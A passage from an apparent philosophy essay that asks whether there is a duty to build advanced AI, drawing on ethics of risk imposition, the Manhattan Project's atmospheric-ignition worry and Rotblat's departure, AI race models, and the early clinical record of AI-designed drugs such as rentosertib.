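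Another answer depends on whether the victim's fate is already settled. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, discusses cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which we can avert a disaster only by making a man in Florida lose his leg or by endangering 40 million Californians. In one version, a dust cloud will kill the single Californian with a certain genetic weakness. Steuwer thinks this person has a full complaint against certain death, even though nobody knows who it is, so the man in Florida should lose his leg. In another version, a roulette wheel picks the victim by pure chance. No Californian faces certain death when we choose, so Steuwer thinks we may endanger them. This explains why blacking out the boxes changes nothing for Zeta. But it makes our duties depend on whether the outcome is truly a matter of chance, which nobody could tell for a new vaccine,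 let alone an AI system.

Policies with several stages create a different problem. Suppose the only way to make a vaccine were to choose 1,000 of the million children by lot and subject them to lethal experiments. Before the draw, the plan raises every child's chance of living from zero to 99.9%. Frick calls this an ex ante rule, meaning a policy that is in everyone's interest to adopt but that later requires somebody to act in a way that badly harms particular people. He doesn't accept that the good odds at the start justify the experiments. He thinks we have to split the policy into stages and justify each act to everyone it affects at the time we do it, and nobody could justify the experiments to a child who had been chosen. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, responds to the same worry by counting both the risks people face and the harms they eventually suffer.

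Splitting the policy into stages matters for AI because companies train, test and release a system over months or years. If tests showed that a medical system would poison one particular town's water, the company could not defend releasing it by saying the townspeople had good odds when the project began.

### Making people share the risks of their own rescue

War is a harsher test of the same idea, because soldiers who protect civilians often kill some of them. In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (2010), the philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a government that has imprisoned 100 innocent civilians and will kill 50 of them at random. Foreign soldiers can prevent this by a method that will kill five of the prisoners or by one that will kill five neutral civilians. McMahan thinks they ought to choose the method that kills prisoners, because it raises each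 prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, while the neutral civilians would be put at risk with no benefit to themselves.

In McMahan's sense, a person is an expected beneficiary only if the rescue reduces her overall risk of harm. Other benefits, such as sweets from the soldiers or a probable rise in income, aren't enough. This standard is demanding for advanced AI, whose defenders often point to economic growth. An extra thousand pounds a year might well be worth a tiny risk to her, but it would not make her someone the project is rescuing.

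McMahan also limits how much danger rescuers may shift onto the people they save. A soldier's job, like a police officer's, requires taking risks, and killing a civilian is usually worse than letting one die. During the 1999 war in Kosovo, NATO pilots flew above the reach of Serbian anti-aircraft weapons, where they could not aim as well. NATO lost nobody but killed an estimated 500 civilians. McMahan thinks the pilots could fairly have shifted some risk onto the Kosovo Albanians they were protecting, but not all of it. A laboratory might likewise have to accept delay and heavy expense before asking its future patients to accept more danger.

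McMahan seems more permissive than Frick about policies with several stages. A military strategy may be in every civilian's interest when the army adopts it, even though carrying it out will later require acts that kill some of them. If the army had to stop whenever an act was no longer in the interest of everyone it endangered, it could never carry out the strategy, so McMahan thinks even the eventual victims had reason to accept the strategy. This is plausible for a war that could not otherwise be fought, but it doesn't show that the army may ignore a safer tactic it discovers halfway through.

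Eggert (2018), in *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention*, thinks McMahan gives too much weight to who benefits. If a rescuer breaks a man's arm while pulling him off a cliff, his survival more than makes up for the injury, but nothing can make up for it if the rescue kills him. Eggert compares a rescue that has a 50% chance of dropping the man with one that has a 50% chance of killing a bystander below, and does not find it obvious that the man should bear the risk. I think he should, because without a rescue he will certainly die and the bystander will be safe.

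Her other objections are better. Some of the people a war is meant to save will foreseeably end up worse off, and their group's gain doesn't make up for that. People who would benefit from a rescue also have even more reason to want somebody else to bear its risks, so we can't presume their consent. Bowen, in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, argues that their actual consent matters even when they disagree. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence raises this problem on a much larger scale. Eggert also finds it perverse to give people less protection because somebody is already wronging them. That objection applies to prisoners of a murderous government, but not to most cancer patients, since nobody has wronged them.

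### Fair practices and rights against risk

Most risks that people impose on one another are not part of a rescue. A stranger's car is no use to me and might kill me, yet I have no right to keep it off the road. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be exposed to danger by other people and asks when other considerations override it. If a risk were allowed whenever its total benefits were greater, a factory could poison its neighbours if it enriched everyone else enough. But requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed to it would rule out driving.

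Hansson's middle way between these rules is to treat risks as something people exchange. Drivers, for example, accept risks from one another. The exchange can also be indirect: I may live near a factory whose products I never use, but buy from another factory that endangers somebody else. He proposes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He notes that a society could pass this test while making its lower class do all the dangerous work, as long as they were slightly better off than they would be outside society. He therefore adds that the system must be equitable, so that each person gets a fair share of the advantages.

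Childhood vaccination passes easily, since nearly every child runs the same small risk and gets the same protection. Whether AI passes depends on how much we include in the system. We should count only the benefits we would lose by refusing the risk. If we included all of modern science, a company could excuse any experiment by pointing to antibiotics and clean water, which have already made almost everyone better off and which we would keep if the company stopped.

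The philosopher John Oberdiek suggests that exposing someone to danger is like laying a trap. A walker who happens to miss the trap is unhurt, but whoever laid it has still taken a safe path away from her. This comparison helps explain the right against risk that Nelkin and Rickless defend. Unlike Frick's test, it shows why a company that risked my life without harming me might still owe me an explanation.

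But it is hard to say how strong the right is. In a passage that Hansson discusses, Robert Nozick asked whether even a very slight chance of violating someone's rights violates them. If it does, nobody may drive. Otherwise, we need a level of risk below which the right lapses, and we can't work out that level from the idea of a right. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that philosophers have so far only sketched an answer. The most sensible version of the right is probably Nelkin and Rickless's, which strong enough reasons can override.

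Rights also help explain compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers what we owe people harmed by useful but risky activities. If an activity was justified to Ann ex ante, it is unclear what complaint she could have when it injures her. On a rights-based view, she is in much the same position as the owner whose house was destroyed to stop a fire. In *Compensating beneficiaries*, Eggert agrees that compensation can be due in such cases, though someone other than the person who infringed the right may have to pay it.

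### Edith, Tom and Rosa

Suppose a company can make a medicine that halves a person's chance of dying over the next ten years. But the factory that makes it will release a pollutant that spreads around the world and immediately kills one person in 20. Edith is 85 and has an 80% chance of dying within ten years anyway. Tom is 25 and has a 1% chance. Rosa is 45, has a 5% chance, and lives in a country that will not get the medicine.

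| Person | Ten-year chance of death without the medicine | Chance that the pollutant kills them | Chance that the medicine saves them | Ten-year chance of death if the company goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edith, 85 | 80% | 5% | 38% | 43% |
| Tom, 25 | 1% | 5% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Rosa, 45, no access | 5% | 5% | 0% | 9.8% |

Out of 100 people like Edith, the pollutant would kill five. Of the other 95, 76 would have died within ten years without the medicine, which would save half of them, so Edith gains a great deal. Tom gets the medicine too, but his chance of dying rises more than fivefold, so he is no more a beneficiary in McMahan's sense than the civilian who gets sweets. With these figures, only people whose ten-year chance of dying is above about 9.5% gain, and most people of working age are below that.

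Tom and Rosa can both object ex ante, so Frick's argument from a single child does not apply. When people's interests conflict, Frick looks for the strongest individual claim. If we measure claims by changes in the chance of survival, Edith's is easily the strongest, because she gains 37 percentage points while Tom and Rosa each lose fewer than five. But that would be an absurd reason to open the factory, because Edith is asking for help while Tom and Rosa are asking the company not to poison them. Tom also has perhaps 60 years of life to lose, while Edith has perhaps six.

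The company's case is stronger if we look beyond ten years, since Tom will be old one day. A 5% risk of death shortens his life by three years on average, so he would gain if the medicine lengthened it by a little over three years. Edith would need only about four months. Bostrom uses this difference between old and young in his argument for superintelligence. Making the factory safer would also help the company's case. If the pollutant killed fewer than one person in 200, Tom would gain even if we counted only the first ten years.

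Rosa would still lose however safe the factory became, because any risk is worse than none for someone who gets nothing in return. She is like the neutral civilians in McMahan's example. On Hansson's test, the company could justify exposing her to the risk by sending her country the medicine, if the factory were safe enough for her to gain overall, but not by pointing out how much Edith gains.

### When everyone lives or everyone dies

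An AI system that replaced the factory might provide the same medicine but have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise kill nobody. This risk is correlated, meaning that people's fates depend on the same event. Every figure in the table would stay the same, and a test based only on each person's prospects would give the same answers. But the factory would almost certainly kill about 410 million people, while the AI system would kill either nobody or all 8.2 billion.

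In one way this makes the AI system easier to justify. The factory kills some people so that their neighbours can have the medicine. The AI system would either kill everyone, leaving nobody to benefit, or work and kill nobody. So the ex post complaint that some people die for the good of others largely disappears. Rosa still has a version of it, because she runs the risk entirely for other people.

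Yet some ways of counting complaints make extinction look far too easy to justify. Steuwer suggests that a defender of the ex post test should discount the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that no one is harmed. That person has a complaint against certain death from the factory, but a complaint only a twentieth as strong against the AI system. Under a test based on the single strongest complaint, a 5% risk of killing everyone would therefore be easier to justify than the scattered deaths of one person in 20, or even one in a million. Such a test doesn't count the same discounted complaint from everyone else on Earth.

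We need some way of counting all those people. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that we should sometimes give priority to preventing a small risk to a very large number of people, contrary to the most popular ex ante and ex post views. Frick also accepts that his own test is not enough. In one version of the trapped miner case, it favours rescuing the miner even though we could expect to save 20 others by making the mine safer instead. Frick thinks this goes too far, and that the greater loss of life must count separately. Rüger objects that a theory is not worth much if it borrows other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer. Still, if 20 deaths are enough to require an extra principle, human extinction certainly is too.

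A correlated risk is also harder to manage. If a vaccine unexpectedly killed one child in 1,000, doctors would probably notice after the first 10,000 injections and stop. An AI system that killed everyone at once would give no such warning. Hansson adds that averages are a good guide to road safety because there are so many accidents that luck evens out. He thinks nothing could even out a nuclear war, however many other decisions people made in the same way. Killing everyone would also end the exchange of risks that makes driving fair, because nobody would be left to take part in it.

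Suppose, though, that the risk of extinction were tiny, the medicine reached Rosa, and everyone gained. Building the AI might then be justified to each person it endangered, but that wouldn't mean anyone had to build it. We think doctors must vaccinate the million children because every one of them will otherwise die and the doctors can easily save them. The acceptable odds only remove an objection to vaccinating them. A company that could pass the same test would still be free to make something else, unless the other steps of the argument for building AI also held.

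## The atomic bomb: building a dangerous technology because of a war

During the Second World War, a number of physicists came to believe they had to help build the atomic bomb, even though it horrified some of them. They feared that Germany would build it first. Some people now give a very similar reason for building AI.

### The fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 Otto Hahn, a chemist in Berlin, discovered that uranium atoms can split and release energy. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years earlier, and he dreaded a war in which only Germany had atomic weapons. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reprints their letter in *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*. Einstein, who signed it, called it "my duty" to tell the president certain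 facts. He asked for a supply of uranium, money for laboratory experiments, and someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, but he did not ask for a bomb. He ended by mentioning that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

Einstein claimed a duty to warn. That is much easier to defend than a duty to build, because a warning requires little sacrifice and leaves the decision to somebody else. Roosevelt responded cautiously. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he set up a committee and gave the physicists $6,000, and the government began a full industrial effort only two years later, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

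Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in exile from the Nazis, went further in a secret memorandum to the British government in March 1940 (extracts in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Seeing a Super-Bomb*, 2013). They thought Germany might well be developing the bomb, since the theory behind it was already in print. No shelter would protect a city, so the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They also said that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use (American Nuclear Society, *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*). They still wanted work to start quickly, even if Britain never meant to attack with it.

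This is an argument from necessity. If shelters had worked, Britain could have dug them without endangering anyone. The argument also limits the bomb's purpose to stopping Germany from using one. But a counter-threat works only if the enemy believes you might carry it out, so the plan put German civilians at risk from the beginning.

People often asked Frisch why he hadn't dropped the idea and kept quiet. He answered that Britain was at war and the idea was fairly obvious, so some German scientist had very probably had it too. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks the fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Germany gave its project serious support earlier than the United States did, and it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on their bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. It mainly lacked scientists, because the Nazis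 had driven so many out.

The Germans gave their bomb project a low priority from 1942 and never came close to a weapon. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known they would fail. His regret is understandable, but it doesn't show that he was wrong to write to Roosevelt in 1939, when he could not have known. The British and American governments are harder to excuse for hardly spying on the German project until late in the war, which Ord finds puzzling given how much they feared a German bomb. He thinks some of the American scientists might have stopped work if they had learned in 1942 that their rivals had given up. Anyone who builds something terrible because of a threat surely has to keep checking that the threat still exists.

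### Could a test set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was discussing possible weapons with other physicists in Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an explosion could start nuclear reactions in the air that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go to see his superior, Arthur Compton.

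In his memoirs Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), drawing on Ord's book *The Precipice*, says he decided that the bombs must never be made without "a firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea. Compton very much wanted to defeat Hitler, but he did not think a wartime rescue could justify risking human extinction.

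Hans Bethe, an expert on the reactions that power the stars, did the first calculations. In a 1991 interview published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), he said that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. In a comment that Horgan added, the historian Alex Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down the concern that remained in 1945. Bethe himself said that Compton never saw the calculations and kept worrying.

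The best-known analysis is LA-602, a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They concluded that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it, even on assumptions that made a fire much easier to start. Wellerstein says the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains at the most dangerous temperature, which was far hotter than any weapon then under discussion could produce. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the reasoning convincing but points out that the report left open a remote possibility of a more complicated kind of burning and called for further work. The report was dated 1946, a year after the first test, so nobody could have relied on it in deciding to go ahead with the test. Physicists repeated the analysis in 1951 and again in the 1970s, with the same result.

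The figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of a global catastrophe had been higher than that, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe denied this in a published letter, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's supposed answers repeat his memoirs almost word for word.

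Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life. But Kent found that LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one. When he asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Most likely, Compton later put a number on his feeling that the risk was small enough, and the project never had a numerical limit.

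If Compton had used that limit, he would have accepted up to a three-in-a-million risk of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, which amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. In a war that was killing millions every year, some people would have accepted that. But the calculation leaves out people who might have been born later. Kent compares such risks with the limits that governments set on radiation, and concludes that a peacetime physics experiment would need a yearly risk no higher than about one in a million billion, even if future generations counted for nothing. Compton's reported limit is about three billion times as high.

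The chance that the physicists had made a mistake may have mattered more than any figure they could calculate. Ord cites a 1954 bomb test that released three times the energy Los Alamos scientists had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would stay inert. They had spent longer on that calculation than on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they knew more by then. The comparison is a little unfair, since it is easier to be wrong by a factor of three about the size of an explosion than to be wrong about whether the atmosphere can burn at all. Still, nobody could have been as sure before the first test as Bethe later sounded.

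No one in charge put the question to anyone outside the project. Ord thinks that a handful of scientists, or even a single country, had no right to decide for everyone else that the checking was good enough. The Nation (2025) recounts Szilard's similar complaint that wartime secrecy gave the public no chance to discuss the bomb at all. The government had reason to keep quiet, since a public debate would have revealed the project to the Germans, but that reason did not apply to a second team of physicists inside the project. Ord suggests that the government could have told one group to make the strongest possible case against going ahead and another to work through the problem from the start.

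If Teller had been right, a German test would have destroyed the world just as surely as an American one, and building the bomb first would have protected nobody. It would have been better to warn the Germans, who had as much to lose. They had a similar worry. When Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction might spread without limit, he got no definite answer. Hitler joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire. He might not have listened to a warning, but a shared danger gives enemies at least some reason to talk.

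### Rotblat leaves and the project goes on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British team because he wanted to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany and he had thought he was working for the same cause.

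Rotblat stayed at first. In a passage quoted in the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he was already unhappy about the work but could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he asked to go home. The security service produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily proved most of it false, but the head of intelligence still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

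Rotblat later explained why others stayed. Many were simply curious to see whether the theory was correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral doubts and were happy to let someone else decide how to use what they made.

Scientific curiosity cannot create a duty to build a bomb. The prospect of losing a career might excuse someone from helping people, as it might have excused the railway engineer. But a physicist who stays at Los Alamos to protect his career is helping to make something that will probably kill people. If the work had become wrong, he would need a much better excuse than a damaged career.

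The argument about Japan is a serious one, but it differs from the argument from deterrence that brought Rotblat to Los Alamos, because Japan wasn't about to build an atomic bomb. The bomb would save soldiers and civilians who might otherwise die in an invasion, by killing people in Japanese cities. About 140,000 people died in Hiroshima within five months. Ord accepts that many estimates of the deaths in an invasion were far higher than the number the bombs would kill. But he points out that the Allies were insisting on unconditional surrender, which they did not need militarily and which the Japanese particularly opposed. If better terms or a clear warning might have ended the war, the bombing was not strictly necessary, and it looked necessary because the Allies had ruled out some of the alternatives themselves.

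A physicist who found this argument convincing could have stayed in good faith, but he would have needed to consider it afresh. A duty that exists because of a threat ends when the threat does, so his old reason could not justify the new purpose.

Projects are hard to stop once they are under way. In June 1944 more than 125,000 people worked on the bomb, and about half of the total spending came in that year. James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, told Szilard that the government had spent two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Ord calls this a terrible reason, and it is, because the money was gone whether or not anyone dropped a bomb. But officials who have to defend a budget will feel pressure to justify what they have spent, and so will the managers of a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres.

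Leaving was not obviously the best choice. Szilard stayed, and in July 1945 he and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a proper chance to surrender. Byrnes opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman. Groves later dismissed many of the people who had signed. Rotblat had no more effect on the bombing than Szilard did, but he stopped contributing to a project he no longer believed in. Forty years later, he said he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if the same situation arose again.

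### Do engineers owe their country AI?

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska call for engineers to work with the government again, as they did when they built the bomb. Karp is the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that works for armies and intelligence agencies, and Zamiska is his deputy. Review of Democracy's *America’s Discontent with Democracy* (2025) summarises their complaint that America needs its best engineers if it is to lead in AI and military software, but these engineers prefer to make apps for sharing photos and ordering food. UTS's *Palintir CEO talks morals* (2025) quotes their claim that the engineering elite has an "obligation to participate in the defence of the nation".

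This could refer to at least two duties. One is a duty to prevent deaths in war, which is a duty of rescue and is owed to people of every nationality. An engineer who accepts it has to count the enemy's civilians as well as her own, and to ask whether a weapon is the best way to save them. She would have good reason to work on air defences that stop missiles from hitting a city, but might have much less reason to work on a system for choosing targets if it made it easier for her government to start a war.

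The other is a citizen's duty to the state, which rests more on gratitude or fairness than on rescue. Priou, who admires the spirit of the book, reads it as telling business leaders to accept a public responsibility. People who grow rich under the protection of an army probably do owe something in return, much as Harris thought that people who benefit from past medical research should contribute to more of it. But they could pay what they owe in taxes, and it is hard to see why they must build AI instead. In *A Republic, If You Can Build It*, Pedersen answers Karp with a list in the same style, arguing that Silicon Valley owes its debt to the world and should repair things in return, starting with the pavements.

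A citizen's duty also applies on both sides. If American engineers must build military AI because their country protects them, so must Chinese engineers. Both could fulfill this duty and leave everyone in more danger. Citizens may still owe something to their country, but we can't conclude from that duty that building the system would save lives overall.

It also matters how much people sacrifice to fulfil the duty. The American Conservative's critical review, *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025), opens by noting that Britain's upper classes suffered the heaviest proportional losses in the First World War. By contrast, a company that wins a defence contract makes a profit. We should be a little suspicious when someone claims a duty to provide what his firm already sells, though the profit doesn't prove that the company has no duty.

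Many engineers have refused to do military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the American military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In early 2026 Anthropic was willing to supply the military but would not let it use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic's position seems coherent. Even if there is a duty to help defend a country, it need not require doing whatever the government asks, just as a conscript's duty to serve does not require obeying an order to shoot prisoners.

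The philosopher Bradley Strawser gave a more careful argument about military technology in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argued that a commander who sends soldiers to do something justified must not expose them to a risk of death unless the risk helps achieve the goal. The commander must therefore use a remotely piloted drone if it can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft. We already think it would be wrong to send a soldier to dispose of a bomb if a robot could do it equally well.

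Strawser's argument is convincing, but only within narrow limits. The war must be just, and the drone must be as good at sparing civilians as the aircraft it replaces. If it were worse at this, the commander would only be moving the danger from his pilots to people on the ground, which is what McMahan criticised in the Kosovo campaign. The commander owes this duty to the people he orders into danger, and it concerns equipment he already has. It is closer to the Chamberlens' duty to share their forceps than to a duty to invent them. Strawser was also defending remotely piloted aircraft, so his argument doesn't show that anyone must build weapons that choose their own targets, let alone AI that might escape human control.

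### If a rival will build it first

Frisch's reason for starting work is now one of the commonest reasons for building advanced AI. If we don't build it, the argument goes, a more dangerous company or country will. UTS notes that Karp and Zamiska worry about China and Russia putting their brightest people to work on national projects. This can sound like a duty to rescue people from war, but the threat here is somebody else's AI, so it falls outside step 1 of the argument from rescue, which concerns only non-AI risks. (The hope that AI might prevent a nuclear war is another matter, because nuclear weapons already exist.)

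The argument can still be good if a careful company could keep a reckless one from finishing, but that depends heavily on what the rival will do. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a mathematical model of two competitors, each deciding when to release a very powerful system. In the model, the winner gets nearly everything, but a catastrophe would ruin both, whoever caused it.

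Tan argues that the two won't slow down even if the catastrophe would be far worse. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each side, a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 for each, and any release now has a 20% chance of causing one. If we release first, we expect to lose 200 from the risk and gain 80 from the chance of winning, for a total of minus 120. If we wait, our rival releases instead, and we expect to lose 200 and gain nothing. So we do better by going first, although both of us would be better off if neither did. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, going first is worth minus 1,920 and waiting is worth minus 2,000. The difference is still 80, because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whichever we choose. Tan calls the range of cases in which both sides race towards a loss the "suicide region".

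The result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead just as soon, and just as dangerously, whatever we do. If waiting gave the rival time to be careful, and this cut the risk from 20% to 10%, waiting would be worth minus 100 in the first case and minus 1,000 in the second. Waiting would be better in both cases, and the worse the catastrophe, the stronger the reason to wait. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can stably cooperate before the race begins if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan's own model starts when the race is already under way. He also describes ways out of the race, such as making companies pay for the harm they risk or requiring the winner to share the prize.

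So even if Tan is right that racing is rational for each side, it would be strange to call it a duty. Each side's reason for racing is that the other is racing, and together they could remove both reasons. They have a duty to try to stop the race before they have any duty to win it. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. He persuaded Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea immediately. We can't know whether it would have worked, but Ord thinks little would have been lost by trying, because Soviet spies already had the secrets.

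Those spies are a separate problem for the rival-first argument. The scientists were racing Germany, but what the Soviets stole from them probably saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Ord expects important ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate, between two months and two years after each discovery. A careful company that hopes to get ahead and then use its lead to work on safety might therefore find that it has no lead.

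Not knowing what a rival is doing can also make things worse. In 1943, with almost no information about the German programme, some American scientists were so afraid of a radioactive attack on food supplies that they began theoretical work on such a weapon. They dropped it when further study suggested that the Germans were unlikely to try. But better information does not always reduce fear, and Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own project if they had known in 1942 how serious the American one was.

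A company that says it must build advanced AI because of a rival is in much the same position as Rotblat in 1943. If the rival gives up, or agrees to stop in a way that others can check, the company loses its reason to build, however much it has already spent. It should say in advance what evidence would make it stop, and look for that evidence much harder than the Allies did.

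## AI-designed drugs: whether a safer rescue is available

A lifeboat crew sets out to save ten people from a sinking ferry. The quick route crosses a bay full of swimmers, and the crew expect to kill one if they take it. The long route round the headland endangers nobody. If they would reach all ten in time by either route, they have to go round. A duty of rescue neither requires nor excuses a dangerous means when a safer one will do.

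Step 3 of the argument for building AI is the necessity condition. In its simple form, a risky rescue is permissible only if no other option would save the same people as surely and as soon, with less danger to third parties and an acceptable burden on the rescuer. Hardly anyone would deny this, but the safer option is usually worse in some way. If the long route takes twenty minutes more and three of the ten drown before the boat arrives, the simple condition no longer rules out the quick route, because the long one doesn't save the same people.

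We then have to compare the two routes with each other, instead of comparing each with staying in harbour. Seven people will live whichever way the crew go, so those seven can't count in favour of the quick route. The crew would be killing a swimmer to save three people. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) treats defensive force in roughly this way: the more harmful option is necessary only if the extra harm it prevents justifies the extra harm it does. If a rescuer must save K people for each one he kills, the dangerous rescue passes when

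extra people saved ≥ K × extra third parties killed.

If K is five and the only alternative is to save nobody, the crew may take the quick route, since ten is more than five. They are not permitted to take it if they could go round.

The same comparison changes the earlier example, in which advanced AI would prevent 620 million deaths in ten years but could be expected to kill 410 million people. If safer tools would prevent more than 210 million of those deaths, about a third, the additional lives saved by advanced AI would be fewer than the lives it could be expected to take. Building it would then be wrong even if killing is no worse than letting die. Whether safer tools could prevent close to that many deaths depends partly on what specialised AI has achieved so far.

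### From proteins to pills

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell. Each is a chain of small units that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in that shape. Determining one protein's shape in the laboratory could take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was shown to predict many shapes about as accurately as experiments, and within two years the company had released predictions for some 200 million proteins. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that AlphaFold has an intuitive understanding of proteins that far exceeds any human's. AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI surpassing biologists, but nobody expects it to escape human control, because it only predicts the structures of molecules.

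But knowing a protein's shape does not cure anyone, and by October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two large trials, it cleared or almost cleared the skin of about 70% of patients, against 11% to 13% on a placebo. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), it also completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% on an existing rival drug, and the FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027.

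Zasocitinib is an awkward example for the argument from rescue. It treats psoriasis, which can be miserable but seldom kills directly. It is also doubtful how much credit AI deserves for the drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and its head of research told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

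AI may have contributed more directly to cancer treatment. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) describe a late-stage trial in which Moderna and Merck use AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour. Primack and Rychlewski regard this as helping with decisions about individual patients rather than developing a new drug. That distinction matters to investors, but not to a patient whose cancer does not return.

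There have been clear failures too. BEN-2293, an eczema treatment from the British company BenevolentAI, failed a mid-stage trial in 2023. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) also lists VRG50635, which Verge Genomics identified with AI as a treatment for ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, and which never got beyond an early trial. Most drug candidates fail, so we can learn little about AI from a few failures, but they do show that a company can't assume a candidate will work just because AI chose it.

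### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis gradually scars the lungs until patients struggle to breathe. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, a Beijing hospital involved in testing the drug rentosertib, reports that about five million people have the disease and that they survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the damage but can't stop or reverse it, so these patients need rescue as badly as anyone.

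Insilico Medicine, the company behind rentosertib, used one AI system to search biological data from scarred tissue and identify TNIK, a protein that helps drive the scarring. It used another to generate molecules that might fit into TNIK's pocket and block it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the resulting pill in 71 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 18 patients to 30 mg once a day, 18 to 30 mg twice a day, 18 to 60 mg once a day, and 17 to a placebo.

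The trial's main purpose was to test safety. At least one new medical problem appeared in 72% of patients on the lowest dose, 83% in each of the other two drug groups, and 71% on placebo. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Serious side effects were rare, with similar rates in every group.

Xu and colleagues also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. On average it rose by 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. A rise is striking in a disease that normally only gets worse, but the groups were tiny. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain an average is, ran from 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these ranges puts the difference between the groups at just below zero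 to about 245 ml, so luck could still explain it. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, coughing improved at the highest dose but the results on quality of life were "largely inconclusive". The trial's 12 weeks were also far too short to show whether patients live longer.

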